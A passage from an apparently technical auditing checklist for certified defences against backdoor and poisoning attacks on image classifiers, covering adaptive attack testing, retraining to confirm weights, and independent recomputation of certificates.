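3. **Run real attacks.** Take the earlier example of 200 images, with 180 classified correctly and 130 certified. If the best attack leaves 155 correct, 25 are undecided, and either a stronger attack or a tighter proof might settle them. The attack should be one designed to beat this particular method. Abad, Krček, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly without certificates, and found that their authors almost never tested attackers who knew about the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the performance of selected defences dropped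 substantially on harder data and against stealthier attacks. If an attack within the budget changes a deterministically certified prediction, there is an error in the proof, the code or the arithmetic.

4. **Confirm the seed, the data order and the software.** Retrain the model from the recorded settings and compare the weights digit by digit. For a bound-based method, check that every deployed weight lies within its certified limits. A weight outside them shows that the certificate describes a different run. Weights inside them don't prove that the bounds are right. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone compressed or fine-tuned the model after certification.

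5. **Recompute a random sample of certificates.** Use double precision and, if possible, different hardware. If 300 randomly chosen certificates all prove correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the total are wrong. It is better to write new code from the proof than to rerun the original program, which would repeat any mistake in a formula. PECAN's formula for more than two classes and the published limit for a class with no votes in bagging are two mistakes that a fresh derivation would expose.
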